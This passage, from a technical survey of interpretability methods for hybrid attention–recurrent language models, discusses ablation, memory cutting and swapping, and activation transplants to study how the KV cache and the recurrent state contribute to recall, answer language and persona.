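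A model could score well above chance in such tasks without having linked any key to its value. In Boesch and Wee's task, a random guess among all possible values would be right 1.9% of the time, but picking a random token from the original list would be right about 26% of the time.

Rival mechanisms can be studied while all of them remain available. *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, 2026) tested nine language models on ten tasks that required linking entities in a text. A causal model combining three retrieval mechanisms reached 95% agreement with the language models' next-token distributions. A hybrid's answer may also reflect a mixture of mechanisms, so the three scores are more informative than which answer ranks first.

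### Exact wording and general meaning

The last design relies on the different strengths of attention and recurrent memory. Ai2 describes recurrent memory as too lossy to recover an exact earlier token but well suited to tracking something that changes. Questions about exact wording should therefore depend more on attention than questions about general meaning do.

Lee and colleagues tested this in Qwen3.5 by letting only attention carry information from the text to the question. The model kept 63% of its normal accuracy on questions whose answers appeared word for word in the text and 46% on the others. It kept 60% when one piece of evidence was enough and 50% when the question required several. These differences are in the expected direction but modest, and the model still answered many questions of every kind. Questions whose answers don't appear word for word may also differ in other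 ways, such as requiring more reasoning.

Results depend on the wording of the question as well as the answer. Lindqvist and Orvieto changed the answers in some documents and checked whether models followed the edited text. With the original questions, a transformer gave the new answer 16.4% of the time and a recurrent model 14.4%. When they replaced each question with the four words that preceded the answer in the document, the figures rose to 73.8% and 60.3%. A benchmark of ordinary questions could therefore hide a difference in exact recall, because both models often failed for other reasons.

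Some tasks need both abilities, so they can't be assigned to either pathway alone (the AND case). One example from *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) is state-based recall, in which the model must track a series of swaps and then look up the item at the resulting position. The paper proves that a hybrid can solve this task with a single change from one layer type to the other. Under a standard assumption about computational complexity, neither a transformer alone nor a recurrent network with limited numerical precision can solve it.

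### What a pathway can do and what it does

The main objection to these designs is that blocking one pathway shows only what the other can do, which may differ from what the model does when both are available. If a hybrid with only local attention can recall Alice's location from 5,000 tokens back, then recurrence can carry such a fact. But the model may still use attention when the location is only 50 tokens back and within the attention window.

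One reply is that the closed route was never available for that task. If a list is too long for the recurrent state, attention must have carried most of the answers, and nobody has altered the model. This is a good answer for the long list but not for a list of eight pairs, which either memory could hold. A smooth accuracy curve from long lists to short ones wouldn't show that attention also handles the short ones, because the model could switch routes without any change in accuracy.

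A second reply is to close each route in turn. In Lee and colleagues' tests, Qwen3.5-4B answered 30.2% of questions correctly with both routes open, 20.2% with only attention, and 5.1% with only recurrence. Recurrence alone could not produce most of the correct answers, so those must have involved attention. This method fails when both routes score well alone, which is where attribution is hardest. The 10-point gap between both routes and attention alone could also be either recurrence's contribution or a side effect of resetting the state.

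Qiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison on long documents in *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures*. They limited either full attention or the other layers to about the last 2,048 tokens and measured how well the model predicted tokens that depend on distant text. Limiting attention made these predictions much worse in every hybrid, while limiting the recurrent layers had little effect. Recurrence evidently couldn't replace long-range attention in these models. But the recurrent layers could still work within 2,048 tokens, so the result doesn't show whether they helped prepare the information that attention retrieved.

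The third approach is to use conflicting contents, which keeps both routes open. This is closest to normal operation, but a model may weigh its memories differently when they disagree. For example, a model that normally adds two matching signals might suppress the weaker one when they conflict.

Training a model with one route closed avoids the conflict, but it also changes which route develops. Cabannes, Beck and colleagues (2025), in *Short window attention enables long-term memorization*, trained hybrids that alternate recurrent layers with attention layers, using attention windows of 128 to 2,048 tokens. The model with the longest window lost the most accuracy on long retrieval tests. They argue that a long window handles so many training examples that the recurrent memory gets little training. Similarly, Qiao and colleagues found that in hybrids combining local and full attention, a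 wider local window delayed the development of long-range retrieval in the full-attention layers. Findings about recurrence in a model trained with a short window may therefore not apply to a model trained with a long one.

### Two routes to the same recall

Cheng and colleagues give the clearest demonstration that good performance doesn't reveal the route. Their models have to complete a later "Anna" with "Oslo" after reading "Anna Oslo". There are two ways to do this:

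- **Recurrence to attention.** This is the textbook induction circuit with a recurrent layer in place of the first attention head. At "Oslo", that layer adds information about the preceding "Anna", a step that Cheng and colleagues call Carrying. Attention builds this into its key for "Oslo", which the later "Anna" matches.
- **Direct readout.** The recurrent layer stores the pair in its state and reads "Oslo" from it at the later "Anna".

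The smallest model has one recurrent layer followed by one attention layer. In the notation used for Mamba-2, and leaving out a factor that depends only on $g$, each head of the recurrent layer outputs

$$y_t = x_t + g \sum_{s<t} \gamma^{t-s}\, \beta_s\, (C_t \cdot B_s)\, x_s$$

The first term is local content, the sum is what the head reads from its state, and $\beta_s$ sets how strongly the head stored token $s$. The researchers varied the retention $\gamma$ and the readout gain $g$. After 20 tokens, an entry keeps 82% of its strength if $\gamma$ is 0.99 but only about a millionth if $\gamma$ is 0.5.

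To tell the routes apart, Cheng and colleagues patch the recurrent layer's output at two tokens. The carrying patch replaces the output at the original "Oslo" with the output from a prompt in which a different word precedes "Oslo". This corrupts the key but leaves the recurrent state unchanged, so a model that reads the answer from the state should be unaffected. The readout patch replaces the output at the later "Anna", where direct readout would deliver the answer. They rescale each replacement to the size of the original output.

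With weak retention ($\gamma = 0.5$, $g = 0.5$), the Carrying patch lowered the right answer's lead over a distractor by 7.07 logits, and the readout patch lowered it by 0.00. With strong retention ($\gamma = 0.99$, $g = 3.5$), the Carrying patch lowered the lead by 0.00 logits and the readout patch lowered it by 24.67. A trial counted as correct if the right answer scored higher than one distractor, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. Recall accuracy was 93.0% with weak retention and 97.7% with strong retention, so accuracy alone would not have shown that the model had switched from one route to the other.

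Accuracy was not high at every point in the transition. At $\gamma = 0.95$ and $g = 2.0$, it averaged 77.2% across five training runs that differed only in their random seed, with a standard deviation of 19.3 points. Cheng and colleagues think some runs completed the attention circuit within the 1,400 training steps while others had begun to shift toward direct readout. In another experiment at this setting, three of five runs developed the attention circuit. Both routes depend on the same short convolution, and all five runs developed the circuit when the researchers gave each route separate parameters. The route a model learns can thus depend on its random seed as well as its design, so a result from one trained model may not hold for another with the same architecture.

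They then looked for the recurrence-to-attention route in larger models. They disrupted Carrying at the earlier token and restored only that token's original key in the next attention layer. In Qwen3.5-4B, the disruption reduced the correct answer's lead by 1.44 logits, and restoring the key brought back 1.42, which they report as 98.3% recovery. Restoring the value instead brought back 0.03, and restoring the query 0.01. Recovery was also nearly complete in a 79-million-parameter hybrid. It was 83.1% in a 318-million-parameter hybrid, where the figure combines two attention layers.

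The 98.3% is a share of the loss from this disruption, not of the model's whole ability to recall. The result shows that recurrence contributed through attention's key, along the path $X \to R \to A \to Y$, but it doesn't rule out direct readout elsewhere in the network. It is also consistent with the finding of Zeng and colleagues that recurrent layers help to build attention's query. Cheng and colleagues disrupted the earlier token and left the query almost intact, so restoring the query could hardly have helped. Recurrence may well help to build both the query and the key.

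The recurrent layer's contribution to the key also seems to be quite local. In the 79-million-parameter hybrid, limiting the layer's short convolutions to the current and previous token did not reduce the recall margin, but removing all earlier tokens from the convolution that feeds the layer's read address eliminated it. Boesch and Wee similarly found that adding a short convolution raised a small gated DeltaNet's recall of 32 pairs from 51.8% to 98.3%, although the gain was only about 13 points with a better learning rate. A behavior attributed to the recurrent layer may therefore depend on its short convolutions rather than its long-term memory.

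### Moving the attention layers

As with MambaVision, it is hard to separate the effect of a layer's type from that of its depth in released language hybrids, and *Multilinguality in Hybrid Attention LLMs* (2026) notes that leading labs almost never explain where they put attention. Researchers can separate the two effects by training models that are identical except for where attention is placed. For example, one model might have attention at layer 3 and another at layer 6. If the answer first becomes readable at layer 3 in the first model and layer 6 in the second, the effect follows the layer type. If it becomes readable at the same depth in both, depth is the better explanation. If only one of the models learns to recall, type and depth interact.

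*Probing Hybrid Language Models for In-Context Recall*, a 2026 study, compared hybrids of 340 million parameters with models that used only attention or only linear attention. The placement of the attention layers determined whether a hybrid could recall information from its context, even though scores on standard language-modeling tests stayed about the same. The study trained probes at every layer and token position. In the attention-only models and the hybrids that could recall, the probes could suddenly read the answer at a particular layer when the model was about to produce it. The hybrids that failed showed no such jump. This is evidence that the effect of a layer's type on recall depends on its depth.

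Cooper and colleagues tested layer order more exhaustively, though only on small models and artificial tasks. On the task with separators, they trained all 16 four-layer combinations of attention (T) and recurrence (S). The 11 models with an attention layer somewhere before a recurrent layer were perfect in every run. The table shows the best runs of the other five.

| Layers, first to last | Best accuracy |
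|---|---|
| TTTT | 87.1% |
| STTT | 70.6% |
| SSTT | 51.6% |
| SSST | 34.5% |
| SSSS | 12.5% |

TSSS and SSST have the same number of layers of each type, but TSSS got every answer right and SSST got only about a third right. In this task, how much an attention layer helps depends on whether a recurrent layer follows it.

In eight-layer models trained to recall values from a list, probe accuracy rose sharply at the first attention layer, wherever that layer was. This was the clearest sign that layer type had an effect. Accuracy also rose sharply at the first layer of an attention-only model, so part of the effect may come from being the first attention layer rather than from attention in general. In some models with long runs of recurrent layers, accuracy rose more slowly across those layers. Cooper and colleagues suggest that recurrence was bringing in pairs from outside the attention window,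 but they have not tested this by intervening on those layers.

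## Cutting and swapping the two memories

An experimenter can make a hybrid's two memories disagree by pausing the model between the context and the question. During the pause, they can empty either the KV cache or the recurrent memory, or replace it with its counterpart from another context. Unlike ablation, this leaves every layer working.

### Two ways to make the cut

Afendulev and colleagues call their version split-prefill, after "prefill", the stage in which a model reads its prompt. They run the model on the context once and save the KV cache $K$ and the recurrent memory $S$. They also count each recurrent layer's short convolution, which stores a record of the last few tokens, as part of $S$. They then load both memories, only $K$, or only $S$ into a fresh run and ask the same question each time. Keeping both gives the ordinary output $Y(K, S)$. Keeping one gives $Y(K, \varnothing)$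 or $Y(\varnothing, S)$, where $\varnothing$ is an empty memory.

Lee and colleagues make the same cuts with masks, in a single pass over the whole prompt. Let $\sigma(t)$ be the segment that token $t$ belongs to, here either the context or the question. To stop attention from crossing the boundary, they add a number to the score between each query position $t$ and key position $s$ before the softmax:

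$$M_{t,s} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } s \le t \text{ and } \sigma(s) = \sigma(t) \\ -\infty & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A score of $-\infty$ becomes a weight of zero, so tokens in the question can attend only to the question. To stop recurrence from crossing, they change the state update:

$$S_t = \begin{cases} w_t & \text{if token } t \text{ opens a new segment} \\ w_t + \mathcal{A}_t(S_{t-1}) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

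Here $\mathcal{A}_t$ is the layer's usual transition and $w_t$ is what the current token contributes. The old state drops out at the first token of the question, so the recurrence restarts from a zero state.

Masking leaves the question's tokens at their original positions, but in split-prefill the question starts at position 0 if the KV cache is empty. Afendulev and colleagues decided against filling the gap with zero keys because the model would still attend to them.

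Split-prefill is also vulnerable to a software fault. Many public implementations of hybrid models load a saved recurrent state only when they process one token at a time. If they receive a whole question at once, they start from a zero state without reporting an error. The run with only the recurrent state then has no context, and its failure wrongly suggests that the state is useless. To detect this, Afendulev and colleagues compare the logits with the saved state and with a zero state. For one model, the largest difference was 0.0000 when they fed in the whole question at once and 12.1 when they fed it in token by token. Runs with both memories would not have revealed the fault, because the model could have answered from the KV cache alone.

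### What "attention-only" leaves running

Both methods use the transport definition of a pathway: they measure which memory carries information from the context to the question. "Attention-only" is therefore a misleading name for the run that keeps only the KV cache. The recurrent layers ran normally while the model read the context, and the stored keys and values depend on their outputs. In Qwen3.5-4B, for example, three recurrent layers come before the first attention layer. After the cut, the recurrent layers still process the question, including whatever attention retrieves from the cache.

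Two experiments on Qwen3.5-9B show how much this matters. When Afendulev and colleagues kept only the KV cache, the model still retrieved 94% of the requested values from dictionaries of 15 to 30 entries. When Zeng and colleagues removed the first recurrent layer and left all attention layers intact, accuracy fell to 5% on a dictionary of only eight entries. Attention can carry the value across the boundary without the recurrent state, but it needs recurrent processing on at least one side. Under the contact definition, recurrence would get much of the credit for the retrieval.

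The result also depends on where in the prompt the experimenter makes the cut. Zeng and colleagues took two prompts with the same dictionary but different questions, ran each up to its second-to-last token, and copied the recurrent state of three layers from one run to the other. In 99% of cases the model then answered the question from the prompt the state came from. By that point the state determines which word the model looks up. An experimenter who cuts before the question can't detect this, because the model then gets the word from the question after the cut.

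### Facts from the cache, language from the state

Afendulev and colleagues designed four tasks to separate the two memories. Two require the model to return a value from a dictionary or an item from a numbered position in a list. In the language task, the context specifies one of 18 languages for the answer, and a classifier checks which language the model uses. In the persona task, the context describes a character such as a pirate, the question is neutral, and another language model judges whether the answer is in character. The table gives average scores in percent.

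| Task | Qwen3.5-4B: both | KV cache only | State only | Falcon-H1-3B: both | KV cache only | State only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dictionary | 100 | 89 | 0 | 100 | 64 | 0 |
| List position | 100 | 98 | 0 | 96 | 83 | 0 |
| Language | 97 | 1 | 70 | 94 | 1 | 79 |
| Persona | 69 | 14 | 49 | 71 | 6 | 28 |

Lack of space can't explain why the recurrent state fails at retrieval, since some of the lists had only four items. *Joint KV-Cache and Recurrent-State Quantization in Hybrid Linear-Attention LLMs* (2026) also calculates that the two memories of Qwen3.5-4B are the same size at about 768 tokens and that the recurrent state is larger for shorter texts, which probably include most of these dictionaries.

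The state may still influence the answer when the score is zero. Accuracy would not reflect a shift too small to change the model's first choice, like the one Kale and colleagues measured in Nemotron-H-8B, so it would be useful to measure logit differences as well.

Retrieval also depends on which part of the KV cache is kept. In Qwen3.5-4B, retrieval failed when Afendulev and colleagues kept the cache only in the lower half of the attention layers. This fits Zeng and colleagues' finding that the main attention layers that look up the answer in the same model are all in the upper half.

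The language scores suggest that the language of the answer depends mostly, but not entirely, on recurrence. Qwen3.5-4B answers in the requested language 1% of the time with only the KV cache, 70% with only the recurrent state, and 97% with both. The interaction is $97 - 1 - 70 = 26$ points, plus whatever the model would score with no context. The cache therefore affects the language of the answer almost only when the state is also present.

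Retrieval showed the same split in all nine models that Afendulev and colleagues tested. The state alone never scored above 2%, while the KV cache alone scored at least 40%. The split for language and persona is less general. In Falcon-H1-34B, the state alone gave the right language 41% of the time and the cache alone 25%. For persona, the cache did better, with 33% against 18% for the state. They ran this model with only one random seed, but Falcon-H1-7B also showed a small advantage for the cache on persona.

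### Crossing two contexts

A state-swap combines the KV cache from one context with the recurrent state from another. Afendulev and colleagues wrote pairs of contexts that gave the same key different values and specified different answer languages. For example, the first context might store "wood" under "mango" and specify French, while the second stores "lamp" under "mango" and specifies German. If the cache supplies facts and the state sets the language, a model given the first context's cache and the second's state should output "wood" in a German sentence.

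This happened in at least 99% of items in both Qwen3.5-4B and Falcon-H1-3B, whichever context supplied the cache. Because both effects appear in the same answer, they are hard to explain by one memory being generally stronger. If the cache simply overrode the state, it would also have determined the language.

In all nine models, the value came from the context that supplied the cache in all or nearly all items. The language came less consistently from the context that supplied the state. It did so in 87% to 89% of items in Falcon-H1-7B and only 71% to 72% in Falcon-H1-34B, so the roles of the cache and state are again less distinct in the larger Falcon models.

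### Naming a language without using it

The KV cache contains the instruction to answer in French, but with only the cache the model answers in English. To test whether the model can still read the instruction, Afendulev and colleagues asked it which language it was supposed to use. With only the cache, Qwen3.5-9B gave the language's English name ("French") in 90% of trials and its native name ("Français") in 5%. With only the recurrent state, it gave the English name in 10% and the native name in 95%.

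The model can therefore retrieve an instruction from the cache without following it. The state-only result is harder to interpret. "Français" correctly names the language and is also in French, so the recurrent state evidently lets the model identify the language as well as use it. The test also covers only 20 languages, and Falcon-H1-3B does not fit the pattern. With only its recurrent state, that model named the language in either form in just 10% of trials, although it followed language instructions well in the main experiment.

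### Recognizing words that were never there

The recurrent state preserves some information about the items in a list, even though the model can't retrieve the items from it. Afendulev and colleagues borrowed a test from research on human memory, in which people study words such as "bed", "pillow" and "dream" and often falsely remember seeing "sleep". The table shows how often the models answered that a word had been in the list.

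| Word in the question | Qwen3.5-4B: KV cache only | State only | Falcon-H1-3B: KV cache only | State only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| in the list | 71% | 98% | 71% | 72% |
| related, but not in the list | 0% | 87% | 5% | 45% |
| unrelated and not in the list | 0% | 10% | 1% | 0% |

With only the state, Qwen3.5-4B can detect that a word fits the list but is poor at detecting whether the word was in it. This is plausibly because related words have similar addresses, so a read for "sleep" returns some of what the layer stored for "dream" and "pillow".

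A second test used compound words. After a list with "sunflower" and "moonlight", Qwen3.5-4B with only its state wrongly recognized "sunlight" in 32% of trials. When only one half of the compound had appeared, the rate was 18% or 5%, depending on which half. It was 10% for unrelated words. The state seems to keep some information about the parts of words without reliably recording how they were combined. Neither effect appears in every model. In Qwen3.5-27B, the false recognition rate for related words was 29% with either memory alone.

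### Three scores out of four

Lee and colleagues applied their masks to more realistic material, 8,200 questions from six datasets with contexts of 84,000 tokens on average. The scores of Qwen3.5-4B, already given, were 30.2% with both memories, 20.2% with only the KV cache and 5.1% with only the recurrent state. Lee and colleagues do not report the fourth condition, in which the model has neither memory and has to guess from the question. If $n$ is the accuracy in that condition, the interaction is

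$$I = 30.2 - 20.2 - 5.1 + n = 4.9 + n$$

Because $n$ can't be negative, the interaction is at least 4.9 points. A positive interaction means that, on average, the memories complement each other more than they replace each other.

Counting questions leads to a similar conclusion. The model could answer at most $20.2 + 5.1 = 25.3\%$ of the questions correctly with one memory alone, so at least 4.9% were correct only when it had both. At most 5.1% of the questions were redundant, meaning the model could answer them with either memory alone. These counts are approximate because two of the datasets give partial credit.

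The Shapley credit also depends on the missing score:

$$\phi_A = \tfrac12\big[(20.2 - n) + (30.2 - 5.1)\big] = 22.65 - \tfrac{n}{2}$$

$$\phi_R = \tfrac12\big[(5.1 - n) + (30.2 - 20.2)\big] = 7.55 - \tfrac{n}{2}$$

Attention's effect is 15.1 points larger than the recurrent state's, whatever $n$ is. Attention's share of the total effect is 75% if $n$ is zero and 80% if $n$ is 5.1. A higher $n$ is unlikely, because the recurrent state would then have made the model worse than guessing. $n$ probably isn't zero either, since one of the datasets, MuSR, lists the possible answers, so some guesses would be right.

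The missing score matters most for estimating the recurrent state's effect on its own. If $n$ is zero, the state by itself adds 5.1 points. If $n$ is 5.1, it adds nothing, and all of recurrence's credit comes from the 10 points the model loses when the state is missing but the cache is present. Part of that loss could be a side effect of resetting the state.

### How training changes the balance

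Fine-tuning on question answering helped the model use its KV cache but not its recurrent state. To correct this, Lee and colleagues added the restricted loss described earlier, with a weight $\lambda$:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} + \lambda\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{rec}}$$

$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}$ is the ordinary fine-tuning loss, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{rec}}$ is the same loss computed under the attention mask, and $\lambda$ is 0.25. Each step takes more computation, so they halved the number of steps to keep the total equal. For comparison, they also trained a version whose auxiliary loss blocks the recurrent state instead. The interactions in the last column follow from the three scores in each row, and $n$ may differ between rows.

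| Training of Qwen3.5-4B | Both | KV cache only | State only | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the released model | 30.2 | 20.2 | 5.1 | $4.9 + n$ |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 34.6 | 25.0 | 5.0 | $4.6 + n$ |
| With the state blocked in the extra loss | 35.6 | 28.0 | 11.3 | $-3.7 + n$ |
| With attention blocked in the extra loss | 38.5 | 23.7 | 22.8 | $-8.0 + n$ |

Training with attention blocked nearly equalizes the two memories. If $n$ is below 8, the training also makes the interaction negative, which would mean that the memories had become partly redundant. But the training may also teach the model to guess better when it can't see the context, which would raise $n$. Without the fourth condition, it isn't clear how much of the increase from 5.0% to 22.8% comes from memory. Better guessing probably doesn't explain the whole increase, because accuracy with both memories also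 improved, mostly on the datasets with longer contexts.

The choice of measure can affect whether fine-tuning appears to shift a model toward attention. In Quest, a text-based game, fine-tuning raised the success rate from 27.0% to 78.5% with both memories, from 6.0% to 52.0% with only the KV cache, and from 2.5% to 4.0% with only the recurrent state. With the cache alone, the model kept 22% of its full score before training and 66% after, which Lee and colleagues interpret as greater reliance on attention. Yet the absolute drop from removing the recurrent state also grew, from 21.0 to 26.5 percentage points.

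Other training data can weaken attention. In *Attention Amnesia in Hybrid LLMs*, Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used worked solutions to mathematics problems to fine-tune hybrids converted from transformers. When one 9-billion-parameter model was then tested on finding an item in a 256,000-token text, its accuracy fell from 67.2% to 9.4%. In a smaller model, restoring attention's old query and key weights raised accuracy on a related test from 65.4% to 76.4%. They did not cut either memory, so the study doesn't measure transport directly, but it is a good reason not to assume that fine-tuning always favors attention.

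### Is an empty memory a fair test?

A model's recurrent state is normally empty only at the start of a text. Zeroing the state while keeping the KV cache intact therefore gives later layers a combination of inputs that never occurred in training. Afendulev and colleagues acknowledge that some of the damage could come from this mismatch rather than from the loss of information.

Research on reusing saved memories suggests that the problem is serious. In *Tail-Replay*, Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026) kept the exact KV cache of a long context and either set the recurrent state to zero or rebuilt it from the last 5% of the context. The table shows average scores on RULER, a set of artificial tests of long-context skills.

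| Model | Original state | State at zero | State rebuilt from the last 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | .960 | .415 | .959 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | .987 | .299 | .985 |
| OLMo-Hybrid-7B | .812 | .215 | .756 |

The most extreme case is a task where the model must follow a chain of variable assignments through 8,000 tokens of text. Qwen3.6-27B scored 1.000 with its original state, .011 with the state set to zero and 1.000 with the rebuilt state. The recurrent state probably did not keep track of the variables across the whole text, since rebuilding it from about 400 tokens was enough to restore the score. Without the rebuilt-state result, the drop to .011 could be mistaken for evidence that it did.

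The rebuilt state may still contain older information, because Liu and colleagues rebuild it from vectors saved during the original run, and attention could already have brought distant facts into those vectors. It is also unclear whether the model needed the recent words themselves or just a state that looked normal. In *LinearKV*, Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026) found that a state from a random 512-token piece of the context worked about as well as one from the last piece, which favors the second explanation. However, they also recomputed about a fifth of the context, which could have repaired the state.

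Models also differ in how much recent text they need. *Just Let Linear States Forget the Distant Past* (Liu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested a later version of the method on the variable task at 16,000 tokens. With a state rebuilt from 16 saved positions within roughly the last 256 tokens, Qwen3.5-4B kept its full score, but OLMo-Hybrid-7B kept only 38.5% of its own. Using 512 positions spread over about 8,000 tokens raised OLMo's figure to 91.8%. Zeroing the state may therefore be mostly a disturbance in one hybrid but remove useful older information in another.

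Swapping a memory avoids leaving it empty, so comparing the swap with the cut suggests how much damage emptiness does. Falcon-H1-3B retrieved 64% of dictionary values with its recurrent state set to zero, but nearly all of them with a state from a context that gave the key a different value. That state could not have supplied the right value, so the 36-point loss from zeroing the state is poor evidence that recurrence normally carries the value. Similarly, Qwen3.5-4B used the requested language in 70% of trials with an empty cache, but in every trial with a cache that contained an instruction to use another language. These comparisons are rough because the swap used fewer languages and a more lenient test for the value, which could appear anywhere in the answer.

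The swap only partly answers the objection, because conflicting memories are also an unusual input. And it tests only what differs between the two contexts. Both of Afendulev and colleagues' contexts contained a dictionary and a language instruction, so anything the state contributes by recording that format was present in every run.

A memory from an unrelated text can be worse than an empty one. In *LatentPort*, Villani (2026) gave Qwen3.5-9B memories that the smaller Qwen3.5-4B had built from 4,096 tokens of a document, after translating them where necessary, and measured the loss on the next 64 tokens. On web pages, the loss was 1.989 with memories from the right page, 2.842 with empty memories and 3.178 with memories from the wrong page. The benefit of the right memories would therefore look about 40% larger if measured against the wrong page's memories instead of empty ones.

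In a separate test on books, Villani included the no-context condition that Lee and colleagues leave out. The loss was 3.246 with empty memories, 3.115 with only the KV cache and 2.368 with both memories. The cache alone lowered the loss by only 0.131, and adding the recurrent state lowered it by another 0.747. Villani did not test the recurrent state alone, so the interaction between the two memories is unknown here too. Moving memories between models is also itself a disturbance, and the translated cache may have worked less well than an original one.

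A better reference would be the story used earlier to define the interaction, which has the same length and format as the full story but leaves out only where Alice is. With it, all four conditions can be run without an empty memory or a conflicting answer. Running the four emptied conditions on the same stories as well would show how much of a loss such as Lee and colleagues' 10 points comes from the missing information and how much from the blank state.

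## Transplanting activations between prompts

Cutting or swapping a hybrid's memories shows which of them carried information from the context to the question, but not which layers turned that information into an answer. To find those layers, an experimenter can copy an internal value from one prompt's run into another's, repeat this at every depth, and see how the answer changes. Kale and colleagues give the most detailed example in hybrids, using the stories about Alice and her ball.

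### Three explanations, three places

Answering "Where is the ball?" takes two lookups, first of the ball's owner and then of the owner's location. Suppose an experimenter copies the final token's residual stream from a run on one story (the donor) into a run on another (the recipient), and the recipient's answer changes. The copied stream might have contained the finished answer. It might have contained only the owner's name, Alice, which the model then looked up in the recipient's facts. Or it might have contained the position of the answer in the list of facts.

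In many pairs of stories, these explanations would predict the same place. Kale and colleagues arrange the facts so that each explanation predicts a different place.

| What the copied stream contains | Donor story | Recipient story | Predicted answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| the finished answer | Alice is in the office | | office |
| the name | the ball belongs to Alice | Alice is in the garden | garden |
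| the position | Alice's place is in row 14 | row 14 puts Bob in the kitchen | kitchen |
| none of these | | Carol is in the hall | hall |

Each story has 17 facts. The recipient's own question is about a pen, and the answer is the bedroom. The recipient story gives no location for the ball's owner, so copying only the word "ball" would not lead to any of the four places.

Let $\Delta\ell(c)$ be the change in the logit of place $c$ when the donor's stream replaces the recipient's. The three scores are

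$$\kappa = \Delta\ell(\text{garden}) - \Delta\ell(\text{hall})$$

$$\pi = \Delta\ell(\text{kitchen}) - \Delta\ell(\text{hall})$$

$$\alpha = \Delta\ell(\text{office}) - \Delta\ell(\text{hall})$$

The key effect $\kappa$ measures how much the answer follows the name, the position effect $\pi$ how much it follows the row, and the donor-answer effect $\alpha$ how much the donor's own answer carries over. Subtracting the change for "hall" removes any change shared by all the places. The garden, kitchen and hall also swap roles across pairs, so a model's bias toward one of them can't produce a key effect.

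In Nemotron-H-8B, just before the last of the four attention layers (layer 40, counting from zero), $\kappa$ was 1.13 and $\pi$ was 0.36. The transplant therefore multiplied the odds of "garden" against "hall" by about 3.1 and those of "kitchen" by about 1.4. These figures come from a version of the task that used arbitrary codes and numbers instead of people and places. The stream there mostly carries the name to look up, along with some information about position.

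### Where the name becomes a place

As the transplant moves up through the layers, $\kappa$ rises and then falls, and $\alpha$ rises in its place. The model does most of the conversion from name to place in the layer across which $\alpha$ rises most. Kale and colleagues located this layer in five sequential hybrids, two parallel hybrids and five transformers, using two tasks for each model except one that failed the accuracy requirement on the second task. In all 23 cases, $\kappa$ peaked at the input to that layer.

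Part of this result is nearly automatic. The score $\kappa$ depends on what the remaining layers can still do with the name, so it has to fall once the transplant comes too late for the main lookup. But $\kappa$ did not have to keep growing until just before that layer. In Nemotron-H, a probe could read the name from layer 29 onward, while the key effect continued to build until layer 40. The largest rise in $\alpha$ lined up with the peak of $\kappa$ in all nine model families. Kale and colleagues estimate that it would have lined up in about three if it had fallen at random among the attention layers involved in the conversion.

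Attention's 95% share of the conversion in Nemotron-H, mentioned earlier, is its share of all the layer-to-layer increases in $\alpha$, with decreases counted as zero. Attention layers 29 and 40 account for most of it. Attention's share is lower on stories with people and places, mainly because the recurrent layers above layer 40 contribute more on those stories. These layers account for 9.2% of the increases with places, compared with 1.6% with codes.

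Attention probably performs much of the first lookup too. In each of the five sequential hybrids, the probe's ability to read the name improved most at an attention layer, although attention makes up a small part of the network. This would happen by chance about once in 40,000 tries, or once in 3,000 if the two closely related Nemotron-H models count as one. However, a probe can't show what information the model uses.

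### What the recurrent layers contribute

To find out what recurrence does between the two lookups, Kale and colleagues used the swap described earlier with two donors, one in which Alice owns the ball and one in which Bob does. They replaced the final-token outputs of certain recurrent layers in the Alice run with those from the Bob run, then transplanted the resulting stream into the recipient just before the main lookup layer.

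They report how much of Bob's lookup the swap creates and how much of Alice's it leaves, each as a share of what the unaltered donor produces. An ineffective swap gives 0% for Bob and 100% for Alice. They chose the layers that had raised $\kappa$ most in a separate profile. As controls, they used the same number of nearby recurrent layers that had hardly raised it.

| Model | Chosen layers: Bob's lookup created | Alice's lookup left | Control layers: Bob's lookup created | Alice's lookup left |
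|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-H-8B | 31% | 10% | 26% | 72% |
| Granite-4.0-H-Micro | 17% | 8% | 2% | 99% |
| RecurrentGemma-9B | 39% | 70% | 0% | 98% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-30B | 51% | 30% | 2% | 100% |

The loss of Alice's lookup is the clearer result, since the control layers in Nemotron-H created almost as much of Bob's lookup as the chosen layers did. General damage probably doesn't explain that loss, because when the two donors had the same owner but different answers, swapping the same outputs left the lookup at 99% to 101% of its original strength. In the first two models, the swap destroyed far more of Alice's lookup than it created of Bob's, perhaps because a stream containing parts of both names matches neither person's fact very well.

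These swaps don't show whether recurrence also brought the name to the final token. Zeng and colleagues tested this on their simpler task, where the question names the word to look up. In Qwen3.5-9B, copying three layers' recurrent state from another prompt nearly always redirected the answer. Giving the same layers the other prompt's input at the final token without changing their state never redirected it. The word must therefore have reached the final token through the recurrent state.

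To check what attention does with it, they also measured how strongly the next attention layer favored the right entry, as a difference in log attention. This difference fell from 5.45 to 1.36 when they took the query from a run without those three recurrent layers, but only to 4.80 when they took the keys from that run. So in this model, recurrence largely determines the query that attention uses to select an entry.

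Transplants, like ablations, can fail because another part of the network compensates. In the 7-billion-parameter Granite hybrid, Zeng and colleagues transplanted the output of one group of recurrent layers, and the next attention layer switched to the donor's entry. But the final answer changed in at most 6% of cases, because a later attention layer still had the original query. Transplanting both groups changed the answer in 90% to 100% of cases. In Qwen3.5-27B, transplanting any single group was not enough, but transplanting several together redirected 98% of answers. Removing those same groups left accuracy at 100%, so ablation alone would have made them seem unimportant.

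The computation is similar enough across models that one model's layers can replace another's. Zeng and colleagues fitted a linear map from the activations of Qwen3.5-0.8B to those of the 1-billion-parameter Granite hybrid, then replaced Granite's recurrent layers before the lookup with Qwen's. Accuracy was 92%, compared with 1% when they removed the layers without replacing them. When they switched off the recurrent mixing in the inserted layers, accuracy was only 28%, so the linear map and the feed-forward parts cannot explain the recovery on their own.

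### Which heads do the lookup

Kale and colleagues ran two tests on heads in the main lookup layer. In the injection test, they took the changes that the transplant caused in some heads' outputs and added them to an otherwise normal recipient run, to see whether those heads were enough to produce the effect. In the clamping test, they clamped the heads during the transplant to measure how much of the effect did not pass through them.

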